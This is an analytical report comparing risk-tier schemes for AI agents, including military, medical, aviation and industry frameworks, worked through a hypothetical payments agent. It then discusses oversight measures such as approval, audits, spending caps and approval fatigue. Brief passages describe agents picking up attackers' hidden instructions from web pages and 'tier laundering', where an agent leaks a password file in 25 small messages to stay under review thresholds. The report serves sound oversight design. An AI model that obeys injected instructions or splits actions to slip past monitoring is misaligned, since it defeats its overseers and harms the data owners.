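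The software's degree of control makes no difference in the negligible column, except for software with no safety impact. It matters most in the critical column, where the index ranges from 1 for autonomous software to 4 for influential software. In the catastrophic column, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get index 1, so if someone could die, a chance to intervene doesn't reduce the required testing unless there are also independent backups.

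MIL-STD-882E is about equipment, but its financial thresholds allow the table to be tried on the payments agent. A €200,000 loss counts as marginal, so the unsupervised payer gets index 3. The delayed payer, which gives a manager 24 hours to cancel, is roughly semi-autonomous and also gets 3. The payment adviser and the unsupervised sorter both get 4, although an error by the adviser can cost 10,000 times as much.

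The table separates these systems better when its thresholds suit the company. If a €200,000 loss counts as critical, the unsupervised payer gets 1, the delayed payer gets 2, the adviser gets 3 or 4 depending on its backups, and the sorter still gets 4. The standard allows military projects to adapt the definitions this way if they get formal approval.

Even with better thresholds, the top category has no upper limit, so software that could kill one person gets the same "catastrophic" rating as software that could kill a thousand.

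### Displays that demand immediate action

An alarm that tells an operator to close a valve within seconds can't move the valve, so it would be at the bottom of the OECD's scale for action autonomy. MIL-STD-882E classifies it as semi-autonomous, the second-highest category, because an accident will follow if the alarm fails or comes late. Software that operates the valve itself, but leaves time for a separate safety system to close it, is in the same category. The standard classifies both by whether someone or something can intervene in time, which is a better guide to the danger than who has the formal power to act.

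The definitions are less clear about slower advice. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose, a doctor has an hour to consider it, and there is no other safeguard. The program isn't semi-autonomous, because nobody has to act immediately, and it isn't redundant fault tolerant, because it has no backups. The obvious remaining category is "influential," but it covers "safety-related" information. MIL-STD-882E reserves that term for marginal or negligible harm, and a fatal dose is catastrophic.

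The table has an index for influential software with catastrophic potential, so assessors presumably interpret the term loosely. If they do, the dose program gets index 3. A cautious assessor who called it semi-autonomous would give it index 1, and engineers would also have to analyse its design and code.

### Rigour before use, not supervision during use

The index determines how thoroughly engineers examine software before it enters service, but not who should approve the software's actions later or how closely anyone should watch them. A company that wanted to use the table for oversight would have to write its own supervisory duties for each index, and rate the system as proposed, before adding those duties.

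The table also doesn't measure risk, as the Department of Defense warns, because it ignores how likely the software is to cause an accident. Two autonomous programs that could kill someone both get index 1, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. Index 1 therefore means only that a design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable.

Engineers then use the results in an ordinary risk assessment. The standard's optional guidance rates a software defect partly by how many independent safeguards remain between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high if none remain, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A human action counts as much as an automatic interlock, which tends to overrate human reliability.

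The Department of the Air Force (2026) is stricter in a supplement for one of its test centres, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex. The supplement puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a project relies on a person as a major safeguard, assessors can't rate the probability of an accident lower than "occasional", which means one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. An occasional fatal accident is still a high risk, so human checking alone can't bring a fatal hazard below high risk.

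Even an error rate of 0.1 looks optimistic for someone who reviews AI advice, given the experiments on automation bias.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers can't use the table until someone has identified a hazard. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) divides the process into four steps: engineers start with that hazard, rate the software's control over it, look up the index, and review whether the required work was successful.

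JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed forces' software safety authorities, includes a step in which engineers identify all of a system's functions and then record what would happen if each one failed. This is feasible for a missile with a fixed set of functions, but much harder for an AI agent that can write its own code.

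Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, warns that existing hazard analyses may not suit the flexibility and uncertainty of some military uses of AI. Mutuel, who works in a US Army safety office, recommends adding a method called system-theoretic process analysis. It starts from the actions a system can take, not from the parts that can break, and considers four ways in which each action could be unsafe. For the payments agent, they might look like this:

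- The agent doesn't make a payment that is needed, and a supplier stops delivering.
- It makes a payment that it shouldn't, such as one to a fraudster.
- It pays at the wrong time, for instance before the goods arrive.
- It stops a series of payments too soon or continues it for too long.

None of these requires a software fault. The agent might follow its instructions perfectly and still pay a fraudster, because nobody told it to check the account number. The method therefore finds hazards that a search for failures would miss, but it still needs a list of actions. Mutuel regards it as an incomplete solution.

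The required tasks may also be less informative for AI. Index 1 differs from index 2 only in requiring engineers to analyse the code as well. Code determines what a conventional program does, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from data. Engineers could read every line of the code that runs the network and learn little about how it will behave.

### Changes since 2012

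The current version of the standard is Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the revisions. Besides minor edits, the revisions add a definition of civilian harm and include its prevention among the requirements that projects may need to identify. None of the listed revisions affects the tables. The Air Force supplement, which is based on Change 1, also matches the standard's index in all 20 cells.

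Change 1 was meant to bring features that protect civilians, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, into safety reviews. Such a feature could affect the index without any change to the table. If it worked reliably and left enough time, software that would otherwise be autonomous could count as semi-autonomous.

Local versions can be stricter. The Air Force supplement keeps the indices but merges the levels of work, so software at index 2 needs the same code analysis as software at index 1.

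A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard. Mutuel lists AI and machine learning among the subjects for the next version and plans to adapt the Army office's criteria for severity and software control.

### The medical regulators' table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a simpler table in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. The table assigns the software a category based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's information in the patient's care. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on health.

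| Role of the information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat or diagnose | IV | III | II |
| Drive clinical management | III | II | I |
| Inform clinical management | II | I | I |

Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, and information that only informs clinical management gives a clinician options or background. For example, software that analyses brain scans to decide how to treat an acute stroke is in category IV.

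The top row includes both software that controls a treatment device and software that only produces a diagnosis, so a system can get the highest rating without acting on anything itself, as with the military alarm. But the medical table gives its two dimensions more equal weight than the military one does. Software that informs decisions about a critical condition is in category II, and so is software that diagnoses a non-serious one.

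The forum also counts a serious condition as critical if patients or other lay people use the software without specialist support. An app that drives the management of a serious condition would then move from category II to category III. This is sensible because a lay user is less likely than a specialist to notice a mistake.

The seriousness of a condition is only a rough guide to the severity of an error. A program that recommends treatment for a mild rash could suggest a dangerous dose. The table would place the program in a low category because the rash is mild, so its developer would need a separate analysis of the harm a wrong answer could cause.

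### Aviation: AI level and criticality

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a scheme specifically for AI. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes four levels, based on the relationship between the system and its human user:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
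- **Level 2:** it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Mutuel uses a finer version of these levels for the US Army, splitting level 3 by whether a person can override the system. Mutuel expects the Army to field systems that people can override, but doesn't include systems they can't override.

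EASA's 2024 concept paper considers an application's criticality separately from its AI level. It then adjusts the developer's objectives to the risk, producing a set of objectives rather than a single index. Some of these require evidence about the training data and the learning process, which addresses the weakness of code analysis for neural networks.

EASA's framework also covers supervision during use. Developers must show that the human role is workable, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

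EASA's test for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work resembles the catch rate. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if people rely on the output for safety without that verification. For example, an AI tool that looks for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts might not need approval if an inspector examines every image independently. It would need approval if the inspector looked only at the images the tool flagged, because nobody would notice a crack it missed.

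Much of this is still provisional. The 2024 concept paper covers levels 1 and 2 and isn't definitive guidance. A proposed new issue adds level 3, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026. Separate draft specifications from November 2025 would implement parts of the EU's AI Act in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA plans to initially limit how critical an AI system can be, and to prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in use. Low-risk applications could then advance sooner, and regulators would gain experience with AI before it is used where a failure could bring down an aircraft.

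## Frameworks that score AI agents on both dimensions

Safety engineers designed their tables for equipment with fixed functions, but several newer schemes are meant for AI agents, whose functions can change whenever someone connects a new tool. Most of these schemes combine autonomy with a second dimension, often the agent's permissions rather than the harm it could do.

### Permissions in place of severity

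IMDA's framework for agents includes a diagram that sets autonomy against action space. It illustrates the four combinations with a software engineering agent.

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists files, but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file, but can't change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, then writes, tests and deploys code by itself |

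The diagram includes no scores or duties. For risk assessment, IMDA instead uses separate lists of factors for impact, such as scope and reversibility, and for likelihood, such as autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent. Access to external systems is on both lists, which is reasonable because it affects both impact and likelihood. An agent that sends data to outside services can leak it, which adds to the impact, and one that reads untrusted web pages may pick up an attacker's hidden instructions, which adds to the likelihood.

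The lists handle the payment adviser better than the diagram does. The adviser belongs in the diagram's mildest cell because it can't move money and a clerk decides on every payment, but its impact is high under the lists because payments leave little room for error. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, so each organisation has to devise its own, as the software company Dayos did for its IT support tickets.

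IMDA also applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent with few security controls by default. IMDA recommends choosing the agent's autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is. This makes severity an input to the decision about autonomy, as in the balancing model of Darapaneni and colleagues.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, distinguishes similar dimensions in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Its term "agency" means roughly the same as action space. AWS points out that an agent can be high on one dimension and low on the other, but its matrix has only four "scopes", and both dimensions rise together from one scope to the next.

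| Scope | Agency | Autonomy | Example: a calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
| 2 | Limited | Limited | Suggests a time and sends the invitation if the user approves |
| 3 | High | High | Books the meeting when the user asks for one |
| 4 | Full | Full | Learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books it unprompted |

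The scope determines which security controls an agent needs in six areas, including logging and data protection. A later AWS post describes the matrix as a way to match the rigour of controls to a system's autonomy.

Agents that are high on only one dimension don't fit the AWS matrix. The unsupervised sorter starts work whenever an invoice arrives, which is typical of Scope 4, but it has far less than the "comprehensive system access" of that scope. The payment adviser can't change anything, so it is closest to Scope 1. AWS doesn't list records of human decisions as a control until Scope 2, so a company that followed the matrix might not record how often the clerk rejects the adviser's recommendations.

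Huang (2025) makes a similar criticism in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A single scale doesn't clearly distinguish a read-only agent that monitors data continuously from an agent that can change data but needs approval each time, even though the two pose different risks. Huang also objects to the label "no agency" because a read-only agent still chooses which data to look at and could expose that data.

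Huang's alternative is a grid with nine cells. An agent gets 1 point if it can only read data, 2 if it can only write and 3 if it can do both. It also gets 1 to 3 points for autonomy, and its risk score is the product of the two. Agents that score 1 or 2 need standard controls, those that score 3 or 4 need enhanced monitoring, those that score 6 need approval from the organisation's leadership, and those that score 9 need a comprehensive security programme with AI-powered oversight.

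One of the article's examples doesn't fit the formula. A fraud-detection agent that analyses millions of transactions a day but can only flag them scores 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang describes the fraud agent as inherently lower-risk because it can't change anything. If that is right, permissions should count for more than autonomy.

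The grid separates permissions from autonomy, but permissions are a poor guide to harm. The unsupervised sorter reads invoices and writes budget headings without review, so it gets the maximum score of 9, the same as the unsupervised payer. The payment adviser gets the minimum of 1. Huang advises organisations to consider the business impact of errors and the sensitivity of the data, but neither affects the score.

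*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a larger grid, with five levels of autonomy and five of agency. It treats laws and security policies as hard limits on each axis. For example, a rule about data access limits agency, and a rule that reserves a decision for a person limits autonomy. This avoids the problem of combining the two levels into a total, but it gives little guidance on systems that stay within both limits.

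### Scores that multiply

Other schemes measure harm more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) introduces a method that starts from the worst thing that could happen if a system made a mistake or someone misused it. It then multiplies four ratings:

**System risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact**

In the full scoring method that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released in November, criticality is what breaks if the system is wrong or unavailable, and impact is the most harm it could plausibly do in one incident. A simple content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change who has access to a company's live systems scores 48. The score puts the system in one of three tiers, and the tier determines how much of a catalogue of about 240 control objectives to apply.

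The Cloud Security Alliance favors multiplying the ratings because a modest restriction on autonomy or permissions can then greatly reduce the score. Halving any rating halves the score. But the ratings overlap, because assessors must judge impact "given the autonomy and permissions you granted". An approval step could therefore lower the score twice, through autonomy and through impact.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a "degree of autonomy" score for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models and rank them by importance. Despite its name, the score also includes impact and tools:

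**R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score**

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The tool score can't exceed 20, and the highest possible total is 38. Agents with at least 28.5 points are in the top tier, those with at least 15.2 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the lowest.

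The tier determines how thoroughly a bank tests the agent. In the top tier, testers attack the agent with malicious prompts, try extreme inputs on every tool and collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning. In the lowest tier, they only need to check the distribution of its outputs.

The table applies the formula to the payments agent. The ratings are estimates based on the paper's definitions.

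| Version | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised sorter | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7.2 | Lowest |
| Payment adviser | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Lowest |
| Payment adviser, harshest plausible ratings | 9 | 1 | 20 | 13.4 | Lowest |
| Unsupervised payer | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 32.2 | Top |

The adviser gets 5 for impact, the paper's benchmark for recommendations to a person who makes consequential decisions. It scores less than half as much as the sorter, although its errors can do far more harm. Even with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score, it would get only 0.6 × 9 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, which is in the same lowest tier as the sorter.

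An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 14, which keeps it in the lowest tier. An agent with an autonomy score of 3 can reach at most 26, so only agents with a 4 or 5 can enter the top tier. The top tier therefore requires both high autonomy and high severity, even though the formula looks like a sliding scale. A bank could use the formula to justify minimal testing of an agent that only advises, even if that advice influences the bank's largest decisions.

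Impact and autonomy also overlap, because Narayanan and Nagaraj define an impact of 10 as direct write access to a trading or credit system with "no human-in-the-loop confirmation". If a bank adds a person who confirms each action, autonomy falls from 5 to 1, and impact could fall from 10 to 5 because the system now only makes recommendations. The first part of the score would then drop from 30 to 3, whereas it would drop to 6 if impact stayed at 10. The formula can therefore reduce this part of the score tenfold however few errors the reviewer catches, but catching 80% of errors would reduce expected harm only fivefold.

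The cap on tools keeps an agent from ranking high just because it has many tools. One agent in the paper's example inventory only indexes documents but has 60 read-only tools. If the formula added the tool points directly to impact × autonomy, this agent would score 32 and rank near the top. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2. Tools add at most 8 points to the final score, so they can't move an agent out of the lowest tier by themselves.

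An agent's tools can still decide its tier if its score is already near a cut-off. A document classifier with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 would score 12.6 without tools, in the lowest tier, but its tools raise the score to 16.2, in the middle tier. The same happens to seven of the 17 example agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap for a simulation and say that a real bank would need to calibrate it.

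### Averages and maximums

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and policy mutability, which is roughly how quickly the system's own decision rules change. Each institution chooses its own weights, and a weighted average of 2.5 or more triggers mandatory controls. Because the ratings are averaged, a low rating on one dimension can offset a high rating on another.

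Suppose an institution weights all four equally. A system with irreversible effects, the widest blast radius and fixed decision rules scores 3, 3 and 1. If it is also fully autonomous, its average is 2.5, so the controls apply. If a person approves its actions, the average is 2 and they don't. The low score for fixed rules partly offsets the high score for irreversible harm. This seems wrong, since a program with fixed rules can make the same disastrous mistake every time.

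Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to prevent this. ARC rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity. The assessor also picks one of the five autonomy levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The tier depends on the average and the highest single rating:

- **Low:** every dimension is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
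- **Medium:** the highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any dimension is 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.

Low-risk agents need basic measures such as documentation and logs. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as an off-switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents may need outside validation, reports to regulators and approval from the company's board.

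As the rule is written, the average never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one rating above 1, and a single 2 is enough for the medium tier. ARC therefore sets the tier by the highest rating alone, although Liu and colleagues say the average helps to separate the low and medium tiers.

A maximum rule can classify a system as high-risk even if it only advises. The paper's example of a decision-support system averages 1.42 and leaves every decision to a person, but it is high-risk because it handles regulated data, such as medical records. The rule depends on accurate ratings, however. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but their example agent gets a 1 for action authority, which ARC defines as read-only or advisory. By their own definitions, full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, which would move the agent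 from medium to high risk.

The rule can also put almost every agent in the upper tiers. Of the seven example agent types, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is medium-risk, because it retains session memory and has access to confidential code. If each of twelve dimensions had an independent 20% chance of a score of 3, about 93% of agents would be high-risk, compared with 36% with only two dimensions.

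Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find ARC too restrictive. They mention software that listens to medical appointments. Britain's National Health Service adopted it despite its high-risk features, and it has made clinicians more efficient. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings help developers build safeguards that keep their products viable. This is a reasonable defence of flagging the dangerous property, but a less convincing defence of applying the same rigorous controls to every flagged agent, including an unsupervised sorter that is in the high tier only because nobody watches it.

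*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also uses a maximum, but to decide who may access an AI system rather than how closely people should supervise it. A system's tier is the highest indicated by any of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its domain, and its intended use and safety record. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, Tier 2 might require registration, and Tier 3 would be open only to vetted organisations.

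Autonomy has five levels, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability would put it in Tier 2. Toh and Jain explain that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a misuse or malfunction. But the framework sets the tier by the highest single rating instead of multiplying the ratings together, so a system already in Tier 3 because of its domain gets no stricter tier if it is also autonomous.

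The model can also restrict systems that do little harm. Toh and Jain put anything offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, which only vetted organisations can use. This would presumably include a simple program sold to sort invoices unattended.

### Four rules on the payments agent

The schemes use different inputs, which makes their rules hard to compare. The next table applies every rule to the same two ratings, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It includes the delayed payer, whose payments a manager has 24 hours to stop, and a version that makes only medium-sized payments. The last column uses a lookup table that the company might write for itself.

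| Version | Autonomy | Severity | Product | Average | Maximum | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting adviser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Light |
| Unsupervised sorter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Light |
| Payment adviser | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Moderate |
| Delayed payer, medium payments | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Moderate |
| Delayed payer, large payments | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | Strict |
| Unsupervised payer | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Strict |

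The product, the average and the maximum all give the unsupervised sorter and the payment adviser the same score, because these rules treat the two dimensions identically and the two systems have the same ratings in reverse. A company needs unequal weights or a lookup table to tell them apart. MIL-STD-882E, for example, gives severity somewhat more influence than control.

The delayed payer that makes medium payments ranks above the payment adviser under the product, level with it under the average and below it under the maximum. A company that chooses a formula therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether two moderate ratings are worse than one high one. The maximum also gives the payment adviser and the unsupervised payer the same score, so it doesn't help a company with limited staff decide which to deal with first.

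Multiplying the ratings does not give expected harm, even though expected harm is a product, because the ratings are only labels for ordered categories. A severity of 3 counts three times as much as a severity of 1, even if the 3 stands for a €200,000 error that costs 10,000 times as much as the €20 error rated 1.

If each extra point meant ten times as much harm, adding the points would be the right method, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. On that scale, the €200,000 error would be four points worse than the €20 error. Removing a clerk who catches 80% of errors would add only 0.7 points, because expected harm would be five times as large.

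Severity would then seem far more important than autonomy, but volume and error rates matter too. In the earlier example, the sorter makes 150 errors a month and the payment adviser makes one every 20 months. This difference of about 3.5 points nearly cancels the difference in severity. None of the four rules in the table includes how often a system acts or how often it is wrong.

A lookup table avoids the false precision of arithmetic. Anyone who thinks the payment adviser deserves strict checks can challenge that one cell without changing the others. But each cell is only as reliable as the judgement used to fill it. Tables also become unmanageable with more dimensions. Two dimensions with three ratings each need nine cells, while ARC's twelve dimensions would need 531,441.

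### Are two dimensions too few?

Autonomy and severity leave out several things that affect risk, and reliability is probably the most important. If the unsupervised payment agent got one payment in ten wrong instead of one in 1,000, its expected loss would be 100 times as large, but its autonomy and severity would be the same. None of ARC's twelve dimensions measures an error rate either.

*Defining AI Agents* lists measures that could help, including how often an agent violates policy and how often a person has to intervene. But a company often has to classify an agent before it has run long enough to produce reliable figures. An assessor could start with a cautious estimate and revise it after a trial.

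Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat goal complexity as a separate dimension, while IMDA includes the related idea of task complexity under likelihood. An agent that extracts action points from a meeting transcript has fewer ways to go wrong than one that applies a nuanced policy on sharing data.

Exposure to attackers matters too. A payments agent that accepts invoices only through a portal for known suppliers is harder to deceive than one that reads every email sent to the company. The two can have the same autonomy, and a fraudulent payment costs the same in either case.

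Reliability, complexity and exposure all affect the probability of an error, so they may not need their own axes. An assessor can consider them under likelihood, where IMDA already puts autonomy. The objection therefore applies to schemes that use autonomy as a substitute for likelihood, but not to those that assess likelihood and severity.

Interactions between agents are harder to score because they aren't a property of any one agent. IMDA gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies could also settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Under ARC, a group of agents gets the highest tier of any member, but this doesn't help if every member looks harmless by itself.

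Narayanan and Nagaraj handle some of these interactions separately from the score, by mapping which agents use each other's output. In their simulation, when a trade-execution agent fails its tests, the system automatically blocks the six agents that depend on it directly or indirectly, including a report formatter that scores only 4.8. This stops bad output from spreading to dependent agents, but it wouldn't detect a conflict between two agents that both work as designed.

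A different objection is that fixed categories become outdated. In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose continuously tracking three dimensions: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and who is accountable for the results. Adjustable cut-offs on these scales would then define the categories. Engin and Hand compare this with body mass index, where cut-offs of 25 and 30 define "overweight" and "obese", and with banks that change the credit score they require as the economy changes.

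Their best example is a diagnostic system that hospitals introduce as an adviser. If clinicians gradually stop overriding it, the system gains authority in practice even though its software and official role stay the same. A hospital could notice this by tracking how often clinicians reject the system's advice. The same measure would help with the payment adviser, since a clerk who used to reject a few payments a month and now rejects none may have stopped checking them. But the recommendations might instead have improved, so the company would need to test whether the clerk still catches known errors.

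None of the three dimensions measures severity. Engin and Hand suggest that risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act could set the basic requirements, while tracking adjusts oversight within each tier. Their proposal is therefore mainly a more detailed way to assess autonomy, and it still needs a separate assessment of harm.

They also recognise that changing categories too often creates uncertainty for companies and regulators. Nobody has settled how to measure a system's position on each dimension, and adding dimensions makes it harder for assessors to agree on every rating. If two assessors have a 90% chance of agreeing on each rating, independently of the others, they will agree on both of two ratings 81% of the time, but on all of twelve only 28% of the time. Liu and colleagues accept that people may interpret ARC's ratings differently.

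A scheme with few dimensions is easier to apply consistently and to challenge, so a company could grade only likelihood and severity and require a short written reason for each grade that covers autonomy, reliability, complexity and exposure. It should also record both grades beside any combined score, since a product of 3 could describe either an unsupervised sorter or an adviser on €200,000 payments.

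## Choosing the form of oversight for each action

After grading an agent's risks, a company has to decide how to handle them. It can have someone approve each action, watch the agent live, audit it later, restrict its permissions, cap its spending, or not give it the task. These measures affect different terms in the formula for expected harm: the number of actions, the error probability, the catch rate and severity.

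| Measure | Effect on expected harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Raises the catch rate | Reviewers get tired, and work waits for them |
| Live monitoring with interruption | Raises the catch rate and stops errors from growing | The action may finish before anyone reacts |
| Later audit | Lowers the future error probability and allows some repairs | It comes too late for irreversible harm |
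| Permission limits | Reduce the number of certain actions to zero | They also block legitimate uses |
| Spending caps | Limit severity | Many small losses can fit under a cap |
| Refusal to automate | Reduces the agent's actions to zero | A person does the work and makes mistakes too |

Prior approval can cover a whole plan instead of one action at a time. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, described in Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, the agent presents its intended steps, and the user edits and approves them before the agent starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may read plans more carefully, but plans probably also need changes more often. Approving a plan won't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

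A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, so an agent also needs a daily or monthly budget. An agent that can transfer at most €10,000 at a time can still lose €200,000 in 20 transfers. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The cap has to cover the whole payroll, so the company could still lose a month's salaries in one run.

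### Matching measures to autonomy and severity

| Combination | Version of the payments agent | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy, low severity | Sorting adviser | Occasional audit, and perhaps no approval step |
| High autonomy, low severity | Unsupervised sorter | Audit of a sample, and permission limits that keep severity low |
| Low autonomy, high severity | Payment adviser | Approval by a clerk, with regular tests of how many errors the clerk catches |
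| High autonomy, high severity | Unsupervised payer | Spending caps, with approval above the cap, or refusal to automate |

Having a reviewer approve every invoice the unsupervised sorter handles would be a poor use of time. If checking an invoice takes two minutes, checking all 3,000 takes 100 hours a month. At €30 an hour, the company would spend €3,000 to prevent about €2,400 of losses, assuming the reviewer catches 80% of errors. In the same 100 hours, the reviewer could spend two hours on each of the 50 large payments.

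Auditing 150 filings a month would take five hours and find about seven errors. If half of the sorter's errors came from one supplier's confusing invoices, the company could correct the agent's instructions and save up to €1,500 a month. The audit reduces harm by preventing repeat errors, even though it comes too late to stop the ones it finds.

The payment adviser already has an approval step, so the question is whether it works. A second clerk who independently caught 80% of errors would raise the catch rate from 80% to 96%. But if the second clerk trusts the first, or both trust the same recommendation, the improvement could be close to zero. It might be better to have one clerk look up the supplier's account number before seeing the recommendation. IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take, because very quick decisions can be a sign of fatigue.

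An agent that makes payments unsupervised needs a limit that works even when the agent is wrong. The company could let it make small payments and require approval for larger ones. If nobody is available to approve a payment, the system should refuse it by default, as IMDA recommends. If the company can't set a reliable cap and has nobody able to judge the payments, it shouldn't automate them.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

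Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle all of its internal IT requests. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the company says that before launch it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
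| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | The agent doesn't touch them |

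Severity and reversibility determine how valuable a good review would be, but a company also needs to know whether anyone can do the review. If a task could do grave damage and no one can realistically review it, an approval step would offer little protection, and it makes more sense not to automate the task.

The lowest tier may be riskier than it looks. The agent proposes a solution, and the user who filed the ticket confirms it or objects. This helps if the agent has misunderstood the request, but an impostor who asks for an employee's password reset will confirm it. Dayos classes these tickets as fully reversible, but resetting the password again doesn't undo whatever the impostor has read in the meantime.

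This is the company's own account, and Dayos sells the platform that runs the agent. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, audit results or figures for how often engineers reject a fix, so it is hard to know whether 60% is too much automation or too little. The percentages also measure shares of tickets rather than of potential harm, and most of the potential harm could easily be in the 10% of tickets that the agent never handles.

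### Four tiers for individual actions

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, proposes a similar scheme based on stakes and reversibility. It has four tiers:

- **Auto:** the agent acts and keeps a log, as when it reads an account balance.
- **Notify:** the agent acts but tells the user, who can revoke the action. Paying a scheduled bill is an example.
- **Approve:** a person must agree first, as with a transfer above a threshold.
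- **Forbid:** the agent may not act alone, for instance to sign a contract. The action is either off-limits or needs several people's authorisation.

The notify tier has no equivalent at Dayos. It resembles the delayed payer, whose manager has 24 hours to cancel a payment. Notification interrupts people less than approval does, but it protects them only if they read the message in time. Feasibility of review is a criterion in the Dayos scheme but not in Bahidika's.

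Both schemes can miss harm that builds up across several actions. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends it out in 25 small messages. Each step might be in one of the two lowest tiers, but together they amount to a serious leak. Bahidika proposes tracking recent actions and moving the next one to a higher tier if the pattern looks dangerous, but hasn't tested this.

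Bahidika applied the tiers to 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, replacing reversibility with autonomy. In that version, every case with actual tangible harm belongs in the forbid tier, whatever the system's autonomy. Of the 41 such cases, 15 involved low autonomy, but a later part of the analysis puts those 15 in the notify tier. Notification would have achieved very little in these cases, because Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action, so people would have been notified of actions they had already approved.

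Bahidika also argues that the forbid tier would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the other 26 cases. But the analysis assigns them to that tier because harm occurred, whereas a company has to choose a tier before it knows the outcome.

### Approval fatigue

Approval works only if reviewers pay attention, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

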